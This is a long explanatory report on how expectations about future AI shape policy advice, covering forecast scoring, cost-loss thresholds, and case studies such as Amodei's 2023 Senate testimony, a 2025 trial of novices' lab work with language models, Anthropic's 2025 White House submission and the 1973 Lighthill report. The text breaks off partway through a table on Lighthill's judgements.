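# How expectations about future AI enter policy advice, and whether explicit forecasts improve decisions

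## What does it mean to base a policy on a forecast of AI?

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date, how widely people will use them, or how they will affect society. Governments need such claims because laws and public bodies take years to build, and developers release several generations of systems in that time. Anyone who advises a government on AI therefore has to make assumptions about systems that do not exist yet, and advisers often leave those assumptions unstated. Over the past decade, a small field of forecasters has tried to turn beliefs about future AI into dated predictions with probabilities, which other people can check and dispute. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda for that field, gives better decision making as the ultimate goal of the work, but even an accurate prediction may do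 little to improve a decision.

### The beliefs behind one recommendation

Suppose an adviser writes that the government should fund a laboratory, starting next year, to test before release whether new AI models can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The advice states no forecast, but it makes sense only if several things turn out to be true. Some model must become able to give that help. It must arrive after the laboratory opens, but not so long after that the government could have spent the money elsewhere in the meantime. People who want such a weapon must be able to get access to the model. The tests must detect the danger, and someone must have the power to hold back a model that fails them.

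Testing AI models for dangerous abilities also involves a forecast, because testers often look for a precursor, a simpler ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AI evaluations, points out that if the dangerous ability can arise without the precursor, a developer may build a dangerous model without noticing. It adds that nobody has a good method for establishing which abilities must come first. The paper holds that evaluators may be able to track the inputs to AI progress, provided that developers have to report them honestly, but would still need an accurate account of how those inputs turn into abilities. It recommends regulation that requires developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations.

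An implicit assumption is a belief about future AI that a recommendation depends on but the adviser does not state. The assumption may well be correct, but when it is unstated, an official who rejects the advice cannot tell whether she disagrees with the adviser about AI, biology or money.

### The same belief in four forms

The adviser could state the central belief, that AI will soon give an amateur real help, in any of these ways. The numbers are invented.

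| Form | What the adviser writes |
|---|---|
| Implicit assumption | "The government should open the laboratory next year." |
| Explicit forecast | "There is a 40 per cent chance that, by the end of 2029, a controlled trial will show a public AI model at least doubling the rate at which untrained volunteers complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks." |
| Structured forecast | "We give 0.8 to the arrival by then of a public model that diagnoses failed experiments as well as a specialist does, and 0.5 to the doubling if such a model arrives. Without one we treat the doubling as negligible. 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4." |
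| Forecast open to challenge | The structured forecast, published with the evidence for both numbers, the names of the forecasters and a way to send them objections. |

Public debate mostly runs on something looser than the second row. "AI will help amateurs build weapons within a few years" is a capability forecast, meaning a statement of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, with or without a probability. An explicit forecast has a defined event, a date and a probability or range, so that somebody can score it later. That precision has a price. Volunteers doing harmless tasks are a stand-in for the people the adviser worries about, and the forecast will never resolve unless someone pays for the trial. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe the same problem on public forecasting platforms, which have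 to replace a broad question about AI with a narrower one that a referee can settle. Narrower targets are easier to hit, so the platforms' dates probably come out too early for anyone who had the broad question in mind. (Their study, for the research organisation RAND, is a synthesis of other people's work, which language models largely drafted and the researchers checked.)

A structured forecast derives its number from stated parts that a critic can examine one by one. The 0.5 in the table is a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of one event given that another happens. A microbiologist who thinks that people learn laboratory skills through practice and not from advice can dispute that figure without holding any view on the 0.8. If she persuades the forecasters to cut it to 0.1, the total drops from 0.4 to 0.08. Outsiders can challenge a forecast when the forecasters publish enough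 of their reasoning for others to find errors, and when outsiders can ask them to respond.

Some forecasters extrapolate from data, for example on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Others pool judgements. In a prediction market, people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities, which the organisers collect and weight. Organisers of either may recruit superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. *The Future of HCI-Policy Collaboration* (2024), which discusses how human-computer interaction researchers might contribute to policy, describes a procedure for pooling judgements that Dardaman and Gupta proposed for AI. The organisers define a prediction problem with clear criteria, invite people with varied expertise to submit numbers with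 their methods and assumptions, and combine the answers according to how far they agree. Some organisers also bring the forecasters together to challenge one another's assumptions and converge on the most likely prediction.

Sarma and colleagues put structured disagreement above consensus, because an official needs to know whether experts disagree about facts, models or values. A pooled estimate of 0.4 may come from ten people who all think 0.4, or from five who think 0.1 and five who think 0.7. The average hides this difference, and an official can recover it only from the experts' documented reasoning.

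### Capability, use and effect

The forecast in the table is about what a model can do, but the government is worried about an attack, which needs its own probability. People may never use an ability that a model has, or they may use it widely with little effect.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in the progress of an AI capability, which are its first existence, probably inside the company that built the system; its deployment in widely used products or workflows; and its measurable effect on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. When American factories took up electricity, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, so the delays may be shorter for AI. But sign-ups measure how widely a product is used and are weak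 evidence of its effects. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different stages.

Much confusion comes from the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions differ, and some describe different stages of AI development. Some refer to a capability, such as doing "most economically valuable work". Some forecasters instead use "transformative AI", which is defined by its effect, changing the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which level the forecaster had in mind. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues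 discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, although the two targets sound much alike.

The choice of what to forecast affects the advice. Sarma and colleagues report that in policy war games in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. The games show that beliefs affect advice, but they cannot show which advice was better. Different policies also need different forecasts. A model that can help to design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so the case for the testing laboratory depends on a forecast of capability, and the laboratory may be needed well before anything that deserves to be called AGI. Retraining schemes for workers depend more on forecasts of how AI will be used and what effects it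 will have. Governments can partly wait to see how wages and employment change, though the schemes take years to set up.

### Calibration and the Brier score

People can check forecasts that state probabilities and dates. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives a hundred events a probability of 0.8 each and about eighty happen, she is well calibrated at that level. A single event cannot show this, because about one in five of the events she rates at 0.8 should fail to happen even if she is well calibrated.

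The Brier score measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average, across all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose five of ten questions resolve yes. One forecaster gives 0.5 to all ten, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the questions apart. Another gives 0.8 to five questions, of which four resolve yes, and 0.2 to the other five, of which one does. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 against his 0.25 because she distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. The Australian weather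 research centre CAWCR calls this ability "resolution" and uses "sharpness" for the tendency to give extreme forecasts.

Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 0.16 if she says so, and a worse score of 0.20 if she reports 100% to get a minister's attention.

Scoring forecasters requires many questions with known answers. Weather forecasters get new ones every day. The arrival of AGI is a single event, and no forecast of it had resolved when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so nobody could be scored on it. Forecasters can build a record on smaller, nearer questions, such as next year's AI test results, but good calibration on those may not carry over to long-range questions.

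Accuracy is only part of what makes a forecast good. Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993), which is about weather forecasting, distinguishes consistency, quality and value. Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they publish. Quality, which the Brier score measures, is the match between forecasts and events. Value is the benefit that decision makers gain by using the forecast, so it depends on the decision they face.

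### When a forecast changes a decision

Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the government does nothing, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, *C* the cost of a safeguard and *e* the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents. Without the safeguard the expected cost is *p* × *L*. With it, the government pays *C* and still faces the part of the harm that the safeguard misses, so the expected cost is *C* + *p* × (1 − *e*) × *L*. The second sum is smaller than the first when

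*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

The decision rule is to adopt a safeguard if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost. This is true when *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*), where *p* is the probability of the harm, *C* is the cost of the safeguard, *L* is the loss if the harm occurs, and *e* is the fraction of that loss the safeguard is expected to prevent.

The rule extends a much older one from meteorology. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson considers someone who can pay *C* for complete protection against a loss *L*, as when a council grits a road against ice. With complete protection, *e* is 1, and the person should act whenever the probability exceeds *C*/*L*. Richardson traces the model to the early twentieth century. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasting, still uses it and credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977).

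Suppose the testing laboratory costs £30 million and would prevent half of a harm that would otherwise cost £200 million. The threshold is then 30 / (0.5 × 200) = 0.3.

| Probability of harm (*p*) | Expected cost without the laboratory | Expected cost with it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 40 | Do not build |
| 0.3 | 60 | 60 | Either |
| 0.4 | 80 | 70 | Build |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | Build |
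| 0.7 | 140 | 100 | Build |

If new evidence moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0.7, the government's choice stays the same, even though the outlook is much worse. If the forecast instead moves from 0.1 to 0.5, the choice changes. This change lowers the expected cost from 100 to 80 if 0.5 is right, but raises it from 20 to 40 if 0.1 was right.

A more accurate forecast therefore has decision value only if it can change a choice, and a large gain in accuracy can be worth less than a small one. If the true probability is 0.7, correcting a forecast of 0.4 improves the expected Brier score by 0.09 but saves nothing, because both numbers are above the threshold. If the true probability is 0.32, correcting a forecast of 0.28 improves the score by less than 0.002, but it moves the forecast across the threshold, which changes the government's choice and saves 2.

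Real weather forecasts show the same thing. Richardson examined five-day rain forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF for the winter of 2001–02. For users whose ratio of cost to loss was about 0.3, a plain yes-or-no forecast captured up to 40 per cent of the saving that a perfect forecast would have brought. Users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing from it. Probabilities served a much wider range of users, since each could act at their own threshold, provided that the probabilities were calibrated and users could take them at face value. This is a good reason to give a minister a probability, such as 0.4, rather than tell her "it is coming". Because a forecast's value depends on the user's threshold, an accuracy score is also a limited guide to how useful the forecast will be to her. A common version of the Brier score, which compares a forecaster with the long-run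 average, equals the value of the forecasts averaged evenly over every possible threshold. On heavy rain, which fell on 2 per cent of occasions, ECMWF's forecasts scored only 0.06 by that measure, where 1 is perfect, but the users who benefited most, those with very low thresholds, got about 0.6 of the possible saving.

Low thresholds are common in arguments about AI, because the losses at issue may be enormous. If *L* in the example rises from 200 to 20,000, the threshold falls to 0.003. Two advisers who put the risk at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent should then give the same advice, to build the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution. The answer is to include diffuse costs in *C*, such as research that never happens and rules that favour large firms over small ones, and to account for how much of the loss the policy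 would prevent, which is *e*. If the laboratory would prevent only a fifth of the original loss of 200, the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.75.

A forecast supplies *p*, and may help with *e* if the forecasters also estimate the risk with the safeguard in place. Sarma and colleagues observe that a decision maker learns little from a bare "20 per cent chance" about whether a given action would shift it. The forecast does not supply the losses, the costs or the tolerance for risk, so two officials can accept the same forecast and still choose differently. Richardson's basic model also simplifies by assuming that every consequence has a numerical value and that the user cares only about average expense over many occasions, whereas a government may face a given AI decision once and count lives or liberties among the losses. The rule also does not cover waiting. A government can agree in advance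 on a trigger, an observable event that will start a policy or a review of it. It can also plan around a scenario, a description of a possible future that need not include a probability, which is one way to proceed when nobody can agree on *p* (see "How can governments act when forecasts disagree?").

### Four links from forecast to outcome

In the laboratory example, the forecast of 0.5 saved 20 because it was accurate, officials used it, it changed their choice, and the new choice worked. With real forecasts, any of these conditions can fail.

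The most important requirement is that a forecast be accurate near the threshold at which the government would act. If forecasters give a probability of 0.5 and the true probability is 0.1, the government is worse off for having listened. Forecasts can also change the events they describe, an effect known as reflexivity. A published warning may lead developers to fix the problem, and the forecast will then look wrong because the warning prevented what it predicted.

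Uptake is whether decision makers consult a forecast and cite it or act on it. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add uptake to the weather model as a compliance rate, the probability that people act when they receive a warning. If there is only an even chance that officials act on the forecast of 0.5, the expected saving falls from 20 to 10, even though the forecast is just as accurate. *Forecasting AI Progress* makes the related point that accurate and precise forecasts are no use if decision makers misunderstand them.

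Officials may read and understand a forecast and still not change their choice, either because the forecast falls on the same side of the threshold as their earlier belief or because they do not decide by thresholds. The US National Academies distinguish how people should decide under uncertainty from how they do decide, and note that psychological factors can lead people to decisions quite unlike those of rational models. The formula above describes how people should decide, and only experiments and case histories can show how they actually do (see "Do people decide better when they are given numbers?").

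Finally, the changed choice has to produce a better outcome. If the forecast of 0.5 is accurate but the laboratory prevents only a fifth of the harm, instead of the half its designers promised, the expected cost of building it now is 30 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 200 = 110, against 100 for doing nothing. The public is then worse off by 10, even though the forecast was accurate and officials changed their decision because of it. Doswell and Brooks concluded in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* that accuracy and value interact in too complex a way for theory to determine what forecasts are worth, so their value has to be measured with the people who use them. For AI policy, each condition is harder to check than the one before. Anyone can score a forecast once its date has passed, and a careful reader can look for it in official documents, but learning whether it improved the outcome requires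 knowing what would have happened under the policy that the government did not choose.

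## How do researchers' expectations reach the people who decide?

Researchers and AI companies bring their expectations to governments mainly by testifying before legislatures, answering official requests for comment, briefing officials in private, and publishing letters and essays that officials may read or hear about. The same belief often reaches officials in several of these ways, and its wording tends to change in the process. The cases below are American because Congress and the federal agencies publish much of what people tell them.

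### Testimony: a warning about biology

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), lists five senators as present. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He described privacy, bias and misinformation as existing problems, and the loss of control over highly autonomous systems as too abstract and distant to legislate for directly. He asked the senators to concentrate on the period two to three years ahead, when people might misuse AI to cause large-scale destruction, above all through biology.

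He began with the pace of progress, writing that the power of an AI system is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that their speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Together, his lowest figures imply growth of about 5.7 times a year (2 × 1.41 × 2) and his highest imply 20 times (5 × 2 × 2). That compounds to 32 times over two years at the lowest rate and 8,000 times over three years at the highest.

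This is a very wide range, and it describes what goes into a model, which is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do in biology. For that prediction, Amodei relied on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. It examined whether AI could supply the harder steps in making a biological weapon, which depend on knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. The systems of 2023 supplied some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this result and saw a "substantial risk" that systems two to three years later would supply all of them if developers did not put appropriate safeguards in place.

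This was a conditional capability forecast with a rough date. It was not an explicit forecast and cannot be given a Brier score, because "substantial risk" might mean 10 per cent or 60 per cent, and Amodei did not publicly define the missing steps.

Amodei used the forecast to support three requests. He asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making machines to the trained models on companies' servers. He also asked it to require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. Finally, he asked it to fund research on how to measure what models can do, because the science of testing them was at an early stage. The forecast matters most for deciding when to require safety tests. Research on measurement takes years to produce results, so it would have been worth starting even if Amodei was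 wrong by a decade.

Senators of both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). But the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes Amodei's forecast about the missing pieces without its condition about safeguards. The forecast described what would happen if developers did too little, and a listener who didn't hear that condition would take it as a prediction of what was going to happen anyway.

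The tests Amodei wanted did not follow quickly. Two years later, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic was still asking the federal government to make leading developers report publicly on their safety testing, a much milder rule than requiring models to pass a test.

### Checking the 2023 forecast

The period Amodei named, July 2025 to July 2026, has ended. The best public evidence comes from the kind of experiment that the invented forecast in the previous section called for. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked on five laboratory tasks that together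 model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and, before being assigned to groups, in the general use of language models.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with language models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five without (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to estimate the effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

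Other results lean slightly towards a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the people with language models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. A larger share of the people with language models also reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked, comparing the groups at each step separately. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

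The trial also produced a numerical forecast, which Amodei's testimony had lacked. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the volunteers with language models would complete the core tasks, and 12 per cent of those without. Both figures were far too high, and the researchers' own planning assumptions of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent were higher still. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was for beginners. It is less clear whether they misjudged how much AI helps, because their figures imply that volunteers with language models would be 2.25 times as likely to complete the tasks, and that ratio lies inside the trial's confidence interval.

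Does the trial refute Amodei? If the models of mid-2025 had been able to lead an amateur through the whole process, more than four people in 77 should have finished, so it counts against the strongest reading of what he said. But several things keep it from settling the matter:

- The models came from the very beginning of his period. The trial ended in August 2025, eleven months before the period closed, and the researchers themselves point to newer biology models that make fewer errors.
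- Amodei's forecast concerned missing knowledge, and the trial measured whether beginners could carry out the work with their hands. Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that they lacked demonstrations more than facts.
- The volunteers were novices. Amodei warned that AI would widen the range of people able to mount an attack, and the people nearest to that ability already have some training. They can also recognise a wrong answer, as a beginner often cannot.
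- The researchers left out the work of acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they split the process into separate tasks. The volunteers therefore had an easier job than a real attacker would.

The safeguards that companies have since adopted make the forecast even harder to check. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. When it launched Claude Opus 4 later that year, Anthropic switched on stricter protections, called ASL-3, against misuse of the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it described as a precaution. The decision shows that the company took its own forecast seriously, but it is weaker evidence that the forecast was right. Because of these protections, Amodei's condition, the absence of appropriate safeguards, may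 not have held for publicly available models. If so, even a complete absence of attacks would not count against his forecast. The trial came closer to meeting the condition because its models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers.

Amodei could have made the forecast easier to score without publishing anything dangerous. Anthropic could have given its list of missing steps to a government laboratory, along with a probability and a date on which to test the newest models against the list.

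### Written submissions: "powerful AI" by 2027

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into a national plan for AI. Anthropic (2025) replied on 6 March with a ten-page document whose forecast is clearer than the testimony's. It defined "powerful AI" as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines; use every interface open to a person doing digital work; reason on its own through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks; and control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Anthropic based the date by which it expected such a system on "current research trajectories", without giving data or a model.

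The company worded its expectation differently in different places, and the differences affect whether anyone can ever call it wrong.

| Anthropic's wording in 2025 | Where it appears | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Submission, section on definitions | Hardly anything, since a later arrival is compatible with "could" |
| Powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" | Submission, introduction | No such system by January 2029 |
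| "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Public summary of the submission | No such system by about the spring of 2027 |
| Powerful AI systems "are going to be developed in the coming years" | Comment on the finished plan, July 2025 | No such system after many years |

Anthropic put its firmest date in the summary, which more people will have read than the submission. An official who relied on the summary would have read a prediction, but the submission describes a possibility, with a firm deadline two years later. None of the four includes a probability.

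As of October 2026, the earliest of these dates has only just arrived, so it is too soon to score any of the predictions. People may still dispute whether they came true after the dates pass. A system would need all four properties to count, and one might well do weeks of digital work without supervision but handle laboratory equipment poorly. Anthropic also named no test for matching a Nobel Prize winner.

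The submission contains narrower forecasts that will be easier to check. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single leading model would take a cluster of computers drawing about five gigawatts. It used this figure to argue for a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027, enough for ten such clusters if none of the power went to running finished models for customers. It also expected dramatic advances within two to four years in abilities that matter for biological weapons and cyberattacks, citing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that many governments support (see "How can governments act when forecasts disagree?").

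Some of Anthropic's requests depend much more than others on when powerful AI arrives. If it were to arrive in 2040, a rush to build 50 gigawatts by 2027 would be hard to justify on that ground alone, but better questions about AI in the Census Bureau's surveys would be useful whatever happens. The submission presents both as responses to the same approaching technology, so readers who doubt the expected date have to work out for themselves which requests would still be justified.

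The White House published its plan in July 2025. The table compares it with the main requests.

| Anthropic asked for | The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) |
|---|---|
| A federal capacity to test powerful models for national security risks | Tests of frontier models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, in partnership with developers |
| Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, lower thresholds for unreviewed chip orders, and more money for enforcement | Closer monitoring of where chips go and new controls on parts for chip-making machines, but nothing on the H20 |
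| Channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, and new security standards | Cooperation with developers against theft and cyberattack, and standards for high-security government data centres |
| 50 gigawatts for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, federal land and new power sources, without a figure or a date |
| AI assistance wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video | Access to frontier language models for all federal employees whose work could benefit |
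| More detailed official data on how workers and firms use AI | Studies of AI and jobs from existing surveys, and a new research hub |

Anthropic wrote that many of the AI Action Plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The two do overlap, but that is poor evidence of influence. The administration received over 10,000 comments on the plan, according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan*, and other commenters may have asked for the same things. Some of the policies also predated the submission, in which Anthropic praised the administration for having made energy supply a priority from its first day.

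Better evidence of influence would be a case in which Anthropic asked for something the administration did not already want. The closest case is its unsuccessful push to restrict exports of the H20 chip to China. Anthropic argued that the chip was especially good at running models to produce text, which had become central to the newest training methods, and that China could not make a chip as good. By the time the plan appeared, the administration had reversed its position and was going to allow the exports.

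The plan does not adopt the forecast either, and it gives no date by which AI will have any particular ability. It comes closest when it states that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and that the risks in American models are likely to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. This is enough to justify testing models as they appear, which the plan recommends, but it is too vague for an official to work out how much testing capacity to build, or by when.

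But the plan also depends on other beliefs about the future. The White House wrote that AI would improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". It later recommended money to retrain workers whom AI displaces, and asked the new research hub to plan for a range of possible effects on jobs. The first statement is a forecast made without evidence, and the recommendations sensibly hedge against it being wrong. The White House also held that slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a shortage of capable models, was keeping the country from the full benefits of AI. Anthropic was forecasting what AI would be able to do, while much of the plan concerned how widely people would use it. The two documents can therefore recommend many of the same policies for largely different reasons.

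### Private briefings

Amodei's testimony also mentions private briefings, which the public can hardly see. He described the biology study "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a fuller briefing in private. He wrote that Anthropic had already briefed a number of US officials and private research institutes, "all of whom found our results disquieting".

There is a good reason for this secrecy, since a list of the steps where would-be attackers get stuck, with notes on which ones AI can supply, would help an attacker. But it also keeps outsiders from checking the forecast. A microbiologist outside the briefings could not examine the steps, ask how the experts had judged the models' answers, or say whether the last steps were likely to be harder than the early ones. The difficulty of the last steps matters a great deal, because a straight extrapolation from "some of the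 steps" to "all of them" assumes that the remaining steps are not much harder.

The public record of these briefings also comes from the person who gave them, and it does not include the officials' names or questions. The officials' disquiet does not show that the briefings led to a decision.

Independent experts who see evidence in confidence can give governments some of the benefit of outside criticism without publication. In a 2025 submission, Anthropic wrote that it had validated its findings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in voluntary exercises with the US and British government institutes for AI safety and security. These institutes could at least disagree on the basis of the evidence. Anthropic also asked for classified channels between AI companies and the intelligence agencies, and for faster security clearances for people in the industry. The government might then see more of the evidence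 behind AI forecasts, but more of that evidence would be hidden from critics without a clearance.

### Letters and essays

Public letters usually address legislators and newspapers at once, and they need wording that hundreds of people will sign, which tends to remove numbers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The demand was specific, but it rested on an implicit forecast that systems somewhat beyond GPT-4 might be dangerous and that six months would be long enough to help. A second statement that year, which Amodei signed, warned of the most extreme risks from AI without giving a date or a probability.

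The pause letter reached the people who decide. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who had signed it, testified beside Amodei at the July 2023 hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, replied to those who wanted a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen" (quoted in Leach, 2026, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*). He compared AI to a gold rush, with everybody trying to get to the gold and few law enforcers around.

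Blumenthal rejected the letter even though he thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", which is sooner than many of the signatories would have said. He disagreed about politics and business, and about whether anyone could make competing companies stop, so a more precise forecast of AI's capabilities would not have changed his mind. A forecast of whether companies would comply with a pause, and of what rivals abroad would do in the meantime, might have helped. Advocates of a pause needed to argue for that forecast too.

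An essay gives an author more room for reasons and doubts, and more formal documents can then cite it. In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, about what powerful AI might do for the world. Five months later Anthropic cited it in the submission to the White House for a fuller account of powerful AI and its implications, and used it again in the public summary to introduce the date. In another field, a technical appendix would serve this purpose. Scenario writers hope for the same kind of reach. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress published in 2025 (see "Does publishing the reasoning behind a forecast get its errors corrected?").

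### Who gives the advice

The forecasts a legislature hears depend largely on whom it invites. Leach studied six hearings on the oversight of AI that the same Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. She read the transcripts for recurring beliefs about AI and found that technology industry representatives dominated. Her figures need some care, because she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one place and gives 21 witnesses in another. Her list also places Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, partly in the industry. At the hearing where Amodei gave his forecast, the other two witnesses were professors.

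Leach argues, more usefully, that senators often repeated the industry's hopes and left out the qualifications. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the senators that his company hoped to build tools to one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems could not do these things. At the next hearing, Blumenthal spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example. The warning about biology lost its condition in much the same way, so this happens to predictions of harm as well as benefit.

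She also describes a belief that AI development is inevitable. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. This is also a forecast, though both men presented it as a fact. It is powerful because it leads people to dismiss a whole class of policies before anyone has compared their benefits and drawbacks. Leach finds it inconsistent with the industry's other claim, that heavy regulation would stifle AI. The two claims are consistent if strict American rules would move the technology abroad without stopping it. Amodei made an argument of this sort when he wrote that giving up AI in the United States would hand it to adversaries. But advice based on this argument depends on a forecast of how quickly foreign developers would catch up, and witnesses should have to state that forecast.

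Leach is openly critical of the industry and worked alone, choosing quotations she considered representative. She does not report how often each belief appeared or how often senators kept a witness's caveats. A witness like Amodei, who runs an AI company and told the subcommittee that slowing AI development might be necessary, also does not fit her account well. Whether such witnesses slant their forecasts to suit their companies is a separate question (see "When can an explicit forecast make policy worse?").

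Nobody seems to have counted how often advice on AI states the forecasts it depends on. Two readers could do this without much difficulty by listing every recommendation in a sample of testimony and submissions, then independently marking whether its author gives a date, a probability and a reason to believe them. In the documents described here, Amodei and Anthropic gave dates without probabilities, and the White House gave neither. These are only a few prominent cases, and more ordinary advice may well be worse.

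## What happened when earlier advice relied on forecasts of AI?

Some public forecasts of AI are now old enough to compare with events. The three below concern British research funding (1973), American jobs (2013) and the training of radiologists (2016). They are famous partly because they caused arguments, so they are not a fair sample of how well people forecast AI (see "How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?"). But each is documented well enough to trace the forecast through to a decision and see where the reasoning failed.

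### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s, British researchers were sending more and more requests for AI funding to the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science. The group at Edinburgh University also wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked for an outsider's view from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a history that draws on Lighthill's papers, puts the work at 39 full days. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four British scientists.

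Lighthill divided AI research into three groups by purpose. Some researchers were automating particular jobs, such as reading printed text or assembling products. Others were building computer models of how the brain and mind work. He expected both groups to make substantial progress over the next 25 years if the first stayed close to industry and the second to psychology and neurobiology. The third group, which he placed between them, worked on general abilities such as problem solving, vision and the use of language. He called this work "building robots", even when it involved no robot, and expected it to keep disappointing people until it lost its prestige and then its funding.

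Lighthill wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect a highly general system, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, in the twentieth century. But some scientists had written to him of an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s, and of machines that exceeded human intelligence by 2000.

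Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. A program with ten options at each step must examine 10ⁿ sequences to look *n* steps ahead, so a computer ten times as fast can search only one step further. Programmers could reduce the search by building in human knowledge, as they had in DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory measurements. But DENDRAL's built-in knowledge was about chemistry and did not help them build a general program. Chess seemed to confirm this. After some 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced English club players, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had written their rules for judging a position. He also saw little reason to trust new promises, because the hopes with which researchers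 had entered the field in 1950 and 1960 had failed.

Martin Lam, a former civil servant, checked these judgements one by one in *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990). The table shows some of his results.

| Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | What Lam found in 1990 |
|---|---|
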